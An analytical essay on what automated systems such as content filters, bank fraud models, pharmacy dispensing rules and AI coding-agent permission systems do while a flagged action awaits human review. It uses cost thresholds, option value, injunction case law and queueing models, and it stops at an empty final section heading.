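# What Automated Systems Should Do While a Human Review Is Pending

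## What a system can do while a case waits for a human

Many organisations use software to screen actions before or shortly after they take effect. Content filters screen posts, fraud models screen payments, hospital ordering systems screen prescriptions, and permission systems screen the commands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs. When the software finds a doubtful case, it flags it, which means passing it to a person for a decision. The person may answer in ten seconds, in five days, or not at all. An interim rule determines what happens in the meantime.

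Suppose a reporter uploads a video of a shooting to a social network, and a filter flags it as probably breaking the rule against graphic violence. Until a moderator watches the video, the network has to either show it to other users or hide it.

A bank customer in Britain orders a transfer of £9,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the bank's fraud model rates the order as a likely scam. Normally the money would have to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the bank may wait up to another 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order resulted from fraud by a third party, according to the law firm CMS's note *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The bank is supposed to use the delay to decide whether to make the payment, as the Regulatory Policy Committee explained in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations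 2024* (2024), its opinion on the government's impact assessment.

When a doctor on a hospital ward orders an antibiotic for a new patient, the drug may already be in an automated dispensing cabinet nearby. In South Dakota, nobody may take out the first dose until a pharmacist has reviewed the order (South Dakota Legislature, *Pharmacist shall review first-dose prescription drug order*, 2000). Medical staff can ask in writing for a defined number of drugs to be exempt in emergencies.

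When a programmer asks an AI coding agent to tidy up a project, the agent may propose a command that deletes a folder. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that asks the user to approve such commands first, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. If the programmer is away, the system can either keep the folder until he returns or delete it without his review.

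None of these cases has a neutral setting. Even if the designer never thought about the wait, the video is either up or down during it. The *flagged action* is the one whose harm or benefit is in doubt, such as showing the video, sending the money, giving the drug or running the command. Its *interim state* is what happens to it between the flag and the human decision.

### Four interim states

If the action *proceeds*, it takes effect or stays in effect, and the review happens afterwards. For example, the reporter's video stays up and a moderator reviews it later.

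A *hold* postpones or suspends the action and keeps everything needed to carry it out on approval. The bank stores the payment order, and if its investigator clears it, the bank sends the money without the customer having to do anything more. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for connecting AI agents to company software. When an agent's request needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of the tool, its parameters, the records involved and the risk assessment, and after approval it resumes from the exact point of suspension. Without the snapshot, the system could run a slightly different command from the one the approver accepted.

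A *halt* refuses the action or stops the whole process, so somebody has to start it again. For example, a shop's card terminal declines a purchase, the bank texts the customer to ask whether the purchase was hers, and after replying yes she has to insert her card again. Unlike a hold, this requires an extra step from the customer, who did nothing wrong, and if she has already left the shop, the purchase never happens.

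In a *restricted state*, the action takes effect in part, with less reach, a lower limit or a way to undo it. The coding agent could move the folder to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* says that Meta puts some rule-breaking posts behind a warning screen. A social network could use the same screen for a post that a moderator has not yet seen.

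The choice among these states matters because flags are often wrong. A *false positive* is a flag on a legitimate action. A *false negative* is a harmful action that the software did not flag, or that the software or a reviewer cleared. Meta uses "false positive" for the mistaken removal of a post, so it would not count a wrong flag that a reviewer catches before the post is removed. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, and the Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day.

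An interim rule applies only while a review is pending, so it can't prevent harm from an action that no filter flagged. It does determine how much a false positive harms an honest customer. If the system holds her payment, she waits up to three more days, even if the investigator eventually gets her case right. If the payment proceeds, she loses nothing. When the flag is correct, a hold protects the victim of the scam, who loses money if the payment proceeds before the review.

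### Describing the state by what happens to the action

Engineers tend to describe a system by what its software is doing, which leads to mistakes about interim states. "We hold the case for review" could describe a network that hides a post until a moderator has looked at it, or Meta's cross-check programme, which delays the removal of posts by listed users and so leaves them up. Anyone who could be hurt by a post, or who wants to read it, cares only about whether it is visible.

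The same confusion can arise with AI agents. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, includes permanently blocking a bank account among the operations that should wait for human approval. Suppose an agent proposes such a block because the account looks like a fraudster's. While the block waits for approval, payments from the account continue. Calling this a hold is correct for the block, but if the worry is stolen money, the payments are the flagged action, and calling it a hold hides the risk.

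Whether the software itself is busy or idle also matters little. In *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent can work on other tasks while its risky request stays on hold, so one pending approval does not freeze the session. Conversely, if an agent stops just after starting a bulk mailing, the mail server keeps sending the emails.

A state described this way also needs something to enforce it, because telling a language model to wait for permission is weaker than making it wait. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions to the model in Claude Code influence what it tries to do but don't change what it is allowed to do, because the surrounding program applies the permission rules.

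### The three choices in an interim rule

An interim rule sets the state that applies when a case is flagged, the time allowed for review, and what the system does if that time runs out before anyone decides (the *expiry rule*).

A system can hold a request and let it expire if nobody approves it in time. When a child tries to buy an app under Apple's family settings, the purchase waits for a parent. If the parent does not approve it within 24 hours, the child has to make the request again, according to Apple's *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy*. On GitHub, a site for storing and releasing code, a release job that needs a reviewer's approval waits for up to 30 days and then fails automatically, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*.

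| Flagged action | State on flagging | Time allowed | Expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's app purchase | Hold | 24 hours | Halt; the child must ask again |
| Software release on GitHub | Hold | 30 days | Halt; the job fails |
| Suspicious UK bank transfer | Hold | Up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline | No further delay; the bank has to pay or refuse |
| First dose from a dispensing machine in South Dakota | Hold | No limit in the rule | None; the hold continues |

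The drug rule in the last row has no time limit, so the starting state continues until someone acts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how reliably a pharmacist reviews the case.

The three parts can vary separately. Two banks could both hold a doubtful transfer for 72 hours, after which one releases the money and the other refuses the transfer. The banks would differ only on transfers that no investigator reached in time. *UPA* keeps the parts separate. Approval lets the agent continue, rejection ends the operation, and a timeout leads to either termination or a further hold, depending on how the organisation has configured it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), another agent design, sets a deadline for each request to a human, and a timeout triggers whatever "safe default" the policy defines.

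People often run the interim rule together with the choice of what to flag. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule for that choice:

$$\text{Escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent refers an action to a person if its estimated chance of success, $p_{\text{success}}$, is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{conf}}$, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if it costs more than the agent may spend without approval, $B_{\text{auto}}$. With a spending limit of $200, the agent refers a refundable $350 hotel booking to a person even if it estimates a 99% chance of success. The rule does not cover whether the hotel keeps the room while the agent waits, or what happens if the traveller is on a plane and cannot answer.

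Choosing what to flag has become more pressing as agents do more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code now defaults to an "auto mode" on most paid plans, in which a classifier screens commands that would otherwise have gone to the user. This changes how many commands wait for a person, but any command that does wait still needs an interim state.

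An appeal is different again, because it comes after a final decision. If a moderator watches the reporter's video and removes it, the interim state is over, and if the reporter complains, they are asking for a person's judgement to be reversed. The distinction is less clear when software removes a post without human review. The platform will probably call the user's complaint an appeal, but it leads to the post's first human review. Until then, the post is in the same position as one on hold, except that nobody will review it unless the user complains.

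### Levels of automation and fail-safe defaults

Engineers were working on this problem well before content filters existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. Their scale of ten *levels of automation* runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts on its own and ignores the human. Two neighbouring levels in the middle matter most here. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the sixth, it allows the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. (At the seventh it acts first and informs the human afterwards, which is to proceed.)

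The interim rules for levels five and six of the scale have the same state on flagging. Both put the action on hold, and an operator who answers promptly would hardly notice the difference. They differ only in their expiry rule, which sets what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Under approval (level five) the action is refused or stays on hold, while under veto (level six) it goes ahead.

Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has one dimension, so more automation has to mean less human control. Shneiderman instead treats automation and human control as separate quantities and aims for a high level of both. A more practical problem for interim rules is that the levels don't specify the length of the wait or allow for a restricted state.

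*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces newer scales for AI agents back to this one. It adopts the five levels of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. An agent with an approver consults the user only when it needs approval in specified risky situations. An observer has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question what happens after someone presses that switch, so the "observer" label does not specify what the system should do in the interim.

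The other old term, *fail-safe defaults*, comes from computer security. It means that a system should refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, and said E. Glaser had suggested it in 1965. They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission will probably lock out a legitimate user, who will soon complain, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists what to forbid lets the wrong person in, and nobody may find out.

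Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, when applied to flagged actions, favours holding or halting. The argument is good where a wrongful refusal does little harm and is quickly noticed, as is usually the case when someone cannot open a file. They offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A policy that sends unanswered cases to a safe default still requires someone to work out which state is safe. For example, suppose a program runs the cooling in a vaccine store. At two in the morning the main compressor fails, and the program tries to start the backup. A safety check flags the command because the backup might overload the building's electrical supply, and it messages the duty engineer, who is asleep until seven. The store is at 5°C and warming by two degrees an hour, and the vaccines spoil above 8°C. Holding the command would ruin the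 stock after ninety minutes, even though the log would record "no action taken". Letting the command proceed would risk tripping a breaker. A restricted state, with the backup running at half power, might avoid both, but someone would have to build it beforehand.

The hold fails in this example because conditions keep changing while the software waits. Waymo's robotaxis had the same problem during a power cut in San Francisco, when cars waiting for remote staff added to the traffic jams, as Smith describes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Hospital rules have had to account for this too. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from a body that accredits American hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review medication orders and rules out automatic approval for whole classes of drug. But it does not expect the review to come first where the delay could harm the patient. Hospitals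 that use this exception should also have a process for checking those cases afterwards, so that staff use it only for emergencies and not for convenience.

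## Comparing the cost of going ahead with the cost of waiting

The hospital exception exists because a late drug can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong one. With any flagged action, the system can err by letting a harmful action proceed or by holding a legitimate one. Whether it should hold the action during review depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### The threshold for a hold

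Let $p$ be the probability that the flagged action is harmful. Let $A$ be the expected harm if a harmful action proceeds until the review, and $B$ the expected harm if the system holds a legitimate action until the review. Letting the action proceed has an expected cost of $pA$, and holding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Holding is therefore better when

$$pA > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > p^* = \frac{B}{A+B}$$

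Suppose a bank customer orders a £9,000 transfer to a new account. If banks recover £4,000 of such a sum from scammers on average, $A$ is £5,000. Suppose also that a delay costs an honest customer £40 worth of phone calls and irritation, so $B$ is £40. The threshold is 40/5,040, or about 0.8%, so the bank should hold the payment even if the chance of a scam is only 1%. Now suppose the money is the deposit on a house and a delay would wreck the purchase, which raises $B$ to £3,000. The threshold becomes 3,000/8,000, or 37.5%. If the chance of a scam is 10%, the bank should hold the ordinary payment but send the deposit.

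With a low threshold, most holds are mistakes. If the bank flags 1,000 ordinary payments and 5% are scams, letting them all proceed means 50 mistakes costing £250,000 in total, while holding them all means 950 mistakes costing £38,000. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman, 2007), an essay on temporary court orders, describes this as a trade-off between the number of errors and their severity. To make the fewest errors, the bank should hold a payment only when it is more likely than not to be a scam. Lichtman thinks there is no general answer to whether the number of errors or their severity matters more.

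Medical researchers use the same formula to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease, although it is not widely used in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as $1/(1+\text{benefit}/\text{harm})$, where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. If treating is like holding, the benefit corresponds to $A$ and the harm to $B$, so the threshold is $1/(1+A/B)$, which equals $B/(A+B)$.

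$A$ should include only the loss that a hold prevents, as the medical version shows. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to a disease that doctors miss, 15 to one they find and treat, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening lowers a sick patient's cost from 95 to 15, a benefit of 80, so the risk threshold for intervening is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%.

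The other mistake is double counting, which Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate with blood clots. If doctors define the disease as having another clot, and also treat another clot as the harm to avoid, they count the risk of a clot twice. A bank would make the same mistake if its fraud model estimated the chance of losing the money for good and the bank multiplied that chance by £5,000, a figure that already allows for recoveries. With that model, the bank should multiply by the full £9,000.

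### When a restricted state is better than both

A restricted state lets some of the harm through and causes some of the disruption. Let $A_R$ be the harm from a harmful action in the restricted state, and $B_R$ the harm to a legitimate one. The expected cost is $pA_R + (1-p)B_R$, which is lower than the cost of either proceeding or holding when

$$\frac{B_R}{A - A_R + B_R} < p < \frac{B - B_R}{B - B_R + A_R}$$

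Suppose the bank sends a fifth of the house deposit at once and keeps the rest until the review. If the payment is a scam, the expected loss falls to £1,000. If a part-payment usually stops the seller from pulling out, the harm to an honest buyer might fall to £600. The part-payment is then the best choice when the chance of a scam is between 13% and 71%. At 37.5%, its expected cost is £750, compared with £1,875 for either holding or sending the whole deposit.

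Such a range exists only if

$$\frac{A_R}{A} + \frac{B_R}{B} < 1$$

A part-payment can be the best choice only if the share of the harm that gets through and the share of the disruption that remains add up to less than one. For the house deposit they add up to 0.4. For an ordinary bill, a creditor who has received only a fifth of the money will probably chase the customer almost as hard as one who has received nothing. If the remaining disruption, $B_R$, is therefore £35 out of £40, the shares add up to 1.075, and the part-payment is never the best choice.

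Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or run a test first. Testing is best when the patient's probability of disease falls between the two thresholds. The test is useful because the doctor learns from it, whereas the bank may learn nothing from a part-payment, which only limits the damage until an investigator looks at the case.

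### How the wait changes both costs

Both $A$ and $B$ depend on how long the review takes. Suppose a post gathers views quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after $t$ hours it has received a share $1 - e^{-t/12}$ of all the views it will ever get. That share is 15% after two hours, 86% after a day, and more than 99.9% after five days.

If a harmful post stays up and a moderator removes it after two hours, the removal still prevents about 85% of the harm. After five days it prevents almost none. If the network instead hides a legitimate news video for five days, hardly anyone will still want to watch it when it comes back. Either way, the interim state has in effect become the final decision. (A hidden cake recipe loses much less, because people will want it just as much next week.)

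When the harm of showing a bad post and the harm of hiding a good one both grow in proportion to views, the threshold doesn't depend on how long the review takes. After two hours, $A$ and $B$ are both 15% of their full size, so $B/(A+B)$ is unchanged. A faster review reduces the harm from each mistake, but it doesn't change which mistake the network should risk.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds a model on this basis. Each post has a cost per period, which is negative if the post is benign, and a lifetime during which people view it. If nobody reviews a post, the platform follows the threshold rule again and keeps or removes it, whichever has the lower expected cost per period. For simplicity, the model assumes that views arrive at a constant rate. Over a five-day lifetime, that would put only 1.7% of the views in the first two hours, compared with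 15% on the curve above, so a platform that relied on this assumption could badly underestimate the harm done early on.

They also describe a case in which there are enough reviewers in total, but all of them start work after the last post's lifetime has ended, so none of them sees a post while it still has an audience.

The threshold changes when the two costs grow at different rates. If most of the money sent to a scammer is gone within the hour, $A$ stays at about £5,000 however long the investigator takes. The honest customer's cost, $B$, rises with each day of delay. At £10 a day, the £40 in the first example is a four-day delay. If the bank answers within a day, $B$ is only £10 and the threshold falls to 0.2%, so faster reviews justify holding more payments.

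The house deposit is different again, because a delay costs the buyer little until the day the money is due and a great deal after that. Suppose investigators answer 90% of cases before that day, at a cost of £20 to an honest buyer, and answer the rest too late, at a cost of £3,000. Then

$$B = 0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 3{,}000 = 318$$

and the threshold is 6%. The average wait would not have been enough to work this out, since everything depends on the slowest tenth of reviews.

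### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied a related question about wilderness. A government can't undo building on a wild valley, but if it waits, it can still build later, when it knows more about what the valley is worth. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. The value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn during the delay.

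Suppose a bank flags a house deposit payment that has a 30% chance of going to a scammer, and a one-day hold costs an honest buyer £100. If the bank had to decide immediately, making the payment would have an expected cost of £1,500 and refusing it £2,100, so the bank should pay. If it holds the payment for a day and an investigator reaches the right answer, the expected cost is only £70. But if nobody reviews the case that day, the bank faces the same choice the next morning, and the hold has added £70 to the expected cost.

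Economists measure the gain in two ways, and Traeger (2014) explains the difference in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker waits. In the example it is £1,500, the difference between a hold with a review (£70) and a hold without one (£1,570). The other measure, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on when companies should invest, is the net value of waiting and learning. Here it is £1,430, the difference between settling the matter now and holding the payment for a review. A designer choosing an interim state needs the net figure because it includes the cost of the delay.

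A hold can take options away from the reviewer. In the vaccine store, a ten-minute hold would have done no harm, but a two-hour hold would have destroyed the stock. The decision to hold should depend on whether the reviewer will still be able to bring about either outcome.

*Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) similarly argues that the main purpose of a court order before trial is to protect the remedies the judge may need later. If a company publishes a rival's trade secret in March, a judge who rules for the rival in October can't make it secret again. Bray wants judges to weigh the costs of acting, the costs of not acting, and the prospect of learning more about both. An order can last a day or a month, and the judge can revisit it.

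Sometimes the only way to learn what an action will do is to let it proceed. Bray points out that when someone challenges a new government regulation before it takes effect, the judge has only rival predictions to go on, whereas afterwards the judge could observe its real effects. For the same reason, a software company that doubts whether an update is safe could release it to 1% of users while engineers review it.

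### Estimating the chance that a flag is right

The rule needs a value for $p$, which past reviews can provide only if the reviewed flags resemble the rest. In that case, if reviewers overturned 30% of flags, then 70% were right, and we can use 70% for the next one. But the reviewed flags often differ from the rest, because reviewers who are short of time start with the cases that look worst.

Suppose a network flags 10,000 posts in a month, and its moderators have time to review the 1,000 with the highest risk scores. They confirm 700 and overturn 300. To estimate how many of the other 9,000 are harmful, the network has moderators review a random sample of 400. Only 20 of those, or 5%, are harmful.

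| Group of flags | Number | Share harmful | Harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, all reviewed | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| The rest, estimated from a random 400 | 9,000 | 5% | about 450 |
| All flags | 10,000 | 11.5% | about 1,150 |

If moderators had reviewed every post, the overturn rate would have been about 88%, not 30%. If the threshold for hiding a post is 37.5%, a network that relied on the 70% figure would hide all 10,000 posts, including about 8,550 legitimate ones among the 9,000 with low scores. Based on a sample of 400, probably between 3% and 7% of the low-scoring posts break the rules, far below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8%, the correction would not have changed the decision to hide them, because even 3% is above that threshold.

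The network should also use 70% for high-scoring posts and 5% for the rest, rather than 11.5% for every post, since each post's score is available. If it can collect a bigger sample, it should divide the posts into smaller groups by score.

The bias can also make flags look less accurate than they are. If a bank reviews a held payment only when the customer complains, it will hear mostly from honest customers, since few scammers want to discuss their payments with an investigator. The overturn rate will then overstate how often the flags are wrong. To interpret a published overturn rate, such as Meta's, readers need to know how cases came to be reviewed.

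Lykouris and Weng call the general problem *selective sampling*. The software learns only from the posts it sends to humans, so each review is useful for more than deciding that post. They are sceptical of setting aside a fixed share of moderators' time for labelling, because it wastes capacity when the number of incoming posts varies. Their algorithm instead sends a post to a priority queue when its estimate of whether posts of that type should stay up is too uncertain, and it allows only one such post in the queue at a time. This is an efficient way to find where the line between keeping and removing should be, but the posts chosen aren't a random sample, so they don't directly show what share of all flags are right.

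Their model also assumes that human reviewers can see a post's true cost, which overstates reviewers' accuracy. If the moderators in the example wrongly judge 3% of legitimate posts harmful and catch every harmful one, about 12 of the 20 posts they labeled harmful in the sample are legitimate, and the true share of harmful posts is closer to 2% than 5%.

### The courts' rule for temporary orders

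Judges face much the same choice when a plaintiff asks for a *preliminary injunction*, a court order that tells the defendant what to do or not do until the case is decided. In 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, cut off its American distributor, American Hospital Supply. The distributor sued and won an order that kept the contract going until the trial. Upholding the order on appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put the test as a formula. A judge should grant the injunction only if

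$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d$$

Here $P$ is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Replacing $H_p$ with $A$ and $H_d$ with $B$ gives the rule for a hold.

The comparison depends largely on whether the harm is "irreparable". The distributor had between $10 million and $30 million worth of unsold staplers, and dealers might now be reluctant to buy them. Normally it could have recovered such a loss in damages, but Hospital Products was insolvent. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to cover the harm to Hospital Products if the order proved wrong. A bank could similarly promise to refund an honest customer's costs after a mistaken hold. This would shift the £40 cost to the bank, but compensating a customer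 for a lost house would be much harder.

Posner said the formula summarized the test courts already used and was not a new legal standard. Swygert, the dissenting judge, asked why the court needed it in that case and pointed out that the majority never put a number on any of the formula's terms. In a later case, *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Will called it "intellectually diverting" and preferred the traditional standards.

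In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, the law professor Linda Mullenix (1987) attacks Posner's approach at length, using an example by John Leubsdorf, whose work Posner drew on. A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare payments. The money is worth $32 a month to him because it would let him buy food in bulk. Over the five months before trial, the agency stands to lose $100 and he stands to lose $160. If he has a 40% chance of winning, refusing the payments has an expected cost of $64 and granting them $60, so the judge should order them. At 38%, the figures are $60.80 and $62, so the judge should refuse. Mullenix thinks it absurd that the decision should depend on a difference of two percentage points in what is really a guess.

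I find this less damaging than it looks.

Near the threshold, the two choices cost almost the same, so a small error in the probability does little harm. For example, if the true chance is 40% and the judge estimates 38%, the expected cost of the mistake is $4.

Mullenix's other objection to the example, that the extra $12 a month is only what the food is worth to the plaintiff, is stronger. Without that amount, both sides have $100 at stake, the threshold rises from 38% to 50%, and the judge should clearly refuse. Errors in valuing the harms can therefore matter more than small errors in the probability, and each side's lawyers will argue for valuations that favor their client.

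Mullenix also argues that probabilities suit repeated events, such as dice rolls and card draws, but not lawsuits, because each lawsuit is unique. That may be right about lawsuits, but a bank that flags thousands of similar payments a month can count how many were scams, so the formula fits automated flags better than the cases Posner wrote it for.

Lichtman accepts the approach but thinks the formula should count gains as well as losses. A wrong decision may cause one side a loss and give the other a gain it can't be made to return, and undeserved gains encourage bad behaviour. If the bank added a scammer's £5,000 gain to $A$ in the house example, the threshold would fall from 37.5% to 23%. The gain should count for something, because profitable fraud attracts more fraud, but Lichtman doesn't claim that gains and losses deserve equal weight, so 23% is probably too low.

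Lichtman and Bray disagree about how much weight to give the judge's prediction of who will win. Lichtman would rely on it because irreparable harms are so hard to measure. Bray would give it less weight because the judge makes it early and with little evidence. For flagged payments, Lichtman's advice looks better when the bank has a good random sample of past cases, and Bray's looks better when the type of scam is new.

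Courts have mostly expressed this comparison in words rather than numbers. In an order about a November 2025 injunction, the Seventh Circuit, the court on which Posner sat, said that a party seeking to suspend an injunction during an appeal must show a likelihood of success and irreparable injury. The court weighs the harms to each side in close cases. A bank that worked this way would release any payment that was probably honest, even if £1 million was at stake and there was a one in ten chance of a scam.

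The Privy Council, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, came closer to Posner's approach in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (Hoffmann, 2009). The bank wanted to close the accounts of Olint, a company that served an investment club the press suspected of being a Ponzi scheme. A Jamaican court ordered the bank to keep the accounts open until the trial. The Privy Council overturned the order because Olint had no arguable case. Hoffmann added that judges should choose the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice" to either side. The lower courts had argued over whether the order required the bank to act or merely stopped it from acting. Hoffmann thought the label didn't matter, since it is "impossible to stop the world pending trial" and either course has consequences.

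### Can harms to different people go on one scale?

The rule compares $A$ with $B$, but the two harms usually fall on different people. One customer loses her savings to a scammer, and another loses a house because the bank held an honest payment. With posts, the two harms cannot even both be measured in money. A false accusation may humiliate one person, while a wrongful hold may stop a reporter's film from reaching anyone. A critic can say that no common scale exists for adding up these harms. The critic can also object to making 950 honest customers wait so that 50 others avoid a scam, even if this reduces the total harm.

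In medicine, the same patient usually bears the risks of both the treatment and the disease, so the patient can decide how to weigh them. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight that reflects how bad the patient thinks it is compared with the disease. With a flagged post, the risks of acting and of waiting fall on different people, so nobody can set the weight in the same way.

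One reply is that the comparison is unavoidable. A social network that hides posts once the chance of harm reaches 20% treats a wrongly shown post as four times as bad as a wrongly hidden one, even if no one there has considered the ratio. This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, though it doesn't show that four is the right number.

In practice, a rough ratio is often enough. With a 5% chance of harm, holding is better if $A$ is more than 19 times $B$, so people who disagree about whether it is 30 or 100 times can still agree to hold. Suppose the bank gives harm to honest customers triple weight. The threshold for holding an ordinary payment rises from 0.8% to 2.3%, and for the house deposit from 37.5% to 64%. If the chance of a scam is 10%, the bank should still hold the ordinary payment and send the deposit. At 50%, whether to send the deposit would depend on the weight, so the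 bank would have to justify its choice of weight.

Lichtman suggests that many harms people call priceless are just hard to measure. For example, an activist whom a court wrongly stops from holding a demonstration might gladly accept enough money to hold ten the following week. That may be true, but the money helps only if someone pays it, and Lichtman accepts that no payment makes up for some losses, such as unjust imprisonment.

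The rule can also be used only within limits. A bank could decide never to place a hold that would leave a customer without money for food and rent, even if comparing the costs favored one, much as due-process rules protect people whose state benefits are in doubt.

None of these replies addresses who chooses the numbers. A bank knows exactly how much it loses to fraud, but it loses no money when a delay wastes a customer's afternoon, and it may never hear that someone failed to buy a house because of one. If it therefore sets $B$ at zero, the threshold is also zero, and the bank will hold every payment that has any chance of being a scam.

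## Predicting how long the review will take

If a delay costs an honest customer £10 a day, a bank may be justified in holding her payment for a one-day review but not for a two-week one. The bank therefore has to forecast the wait before deciding what to do with the payment in the meantime. The wait depends mostly on how close the reviewers are to full capacity. When they are almost at capacity, a small rise in workload can turn a wait of minutes into one of hours.

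### Why waits grow steeply near full capacity

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. One reviewer takes them in order of arrival and decides an average of $\mu$ an hour. As long as $\lambda$ is below $\mu$, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision, including the review itself, is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose the reviewer can decide 100 cases an hour, which means that a case takes 36 seconds on average once she opens it.

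| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | One case in ten takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99 | 1 hour | 2 hours 18 minutes |

From the first row to the last, the workload rises by less than a quarter, but the wait becomes twenty times as long. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the reviewer needs spare capacity to clear them. At 80 arrivals an hour she has room for 20 more, and at 99 she has room for one. She can't use quiet spells to get ahead, because the next cases have not arrived yet.

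For the same reason, a small increase in review capacity can greatly reduce delays. At 99 arrivals an hour, raising capacity from 100 decisions an hour to 105 would cut the mean time from an hour to ten minutes.

Splitting the work among several people changes the figures less than one might expect. If ten reviewers each decide ten cases an hour and 95 arrive each hour, a case waits about ten minutes on average before its review starts, and the review takes another six.

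The formula applies to a queue that has settled, and a queue near full capacity takes a long time to settle. At 99 arrivals an hour, the average wait grows for weeks, so a team can appear to be coping for several shifts. The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency.

### What a surge leaves behind

The queue grows for as long as arrivals exceed capacity. Suppose 120 cases an hour arrive for five hours, and the team can still decide only 100 an hour. Ignoring random variation, the backlog grows by 20 cases an hour and reaches 100 by the end of the surge. If arrivals then drop back to 80 an hour, the team can clear 20 cases an hour from the backlog, so clearing it takes another five hours.

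The longest wait is an hour, for a case that arrives just as the surge ends. Over the ten hours, 1,000 cases wait half an hour on average, even though cases arrive at the normal rate for half of that time. If the team's normal load had been 95 cases an hour, the same backlog would have taken 20 hours to clear.

Extra staff help most if they come early and stay on. Ten more decisions an hour from the start of the surge would halve the backlog to 50. If the extra staff stayed after the surge, the team would clear those 50 cases in 1 hour 40 minutes.

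A designer can estimate the wait at any moment by dividing the number of cases ahead by the number of decisions the team makes per hour. With 60 cases ahead and 100 decisions an hour, a new case will wait about 36 minutes. This is safer than relying on the average wait of recently finished reviews, because that average stops changing if the reviewers all go home, even though the queue keeps growing.

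### Who waits longest when urgent cases go first

Most review teams don't work strictly in order of arrival. Suppose 20 of the 95 cases that arrive each hour are urgent, and the reviewer always opens those first. The average wait before she opens a case falls from over 11 minutes to 43 seconds for urgent cases and rises to 14 minutes for the others. This trade-off is good for everybody in ordinary conditions.

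In a surge, all the delay falls on the lowest-priority cases. Suppose the surge of 120 cases an hour includes 20 urgent, 80 ordinary and 20 low-priority cases. The urgent and ordinary cases use up all 100 decisions an hour, so nobody looks at a low-priority case for five hours. The low-priority cases that arrived first wait longest. A team can prevent this by reserving a few decisions an hour for old cases, or by raising a case's priority as it ages.

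Priority should depend on how much an hour of delay costs and how long the review will take. For example, if each hour of delay costs £10 for a one-minute case and £30 for a five-minute case, the reviewer should take the one-minute case first, because its hourly delay cost is higher per minute of review (£10 compared with £6).

The harm a delay causes depends on what the system does in the meantime. If a network leaves flagged posts up, its moderators should start with those that are probably harmful and gaining views quickly. If it hides them, the harmful ones do no damage while they wait, and the most urgent posts are those that are probably legitimate and will soon be out of date. If a network switches from showing flagged posts to hiding them but keeps its old review order, its moderators will start with posts that can wait.

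### Sending fewer cases to review when the queue is long

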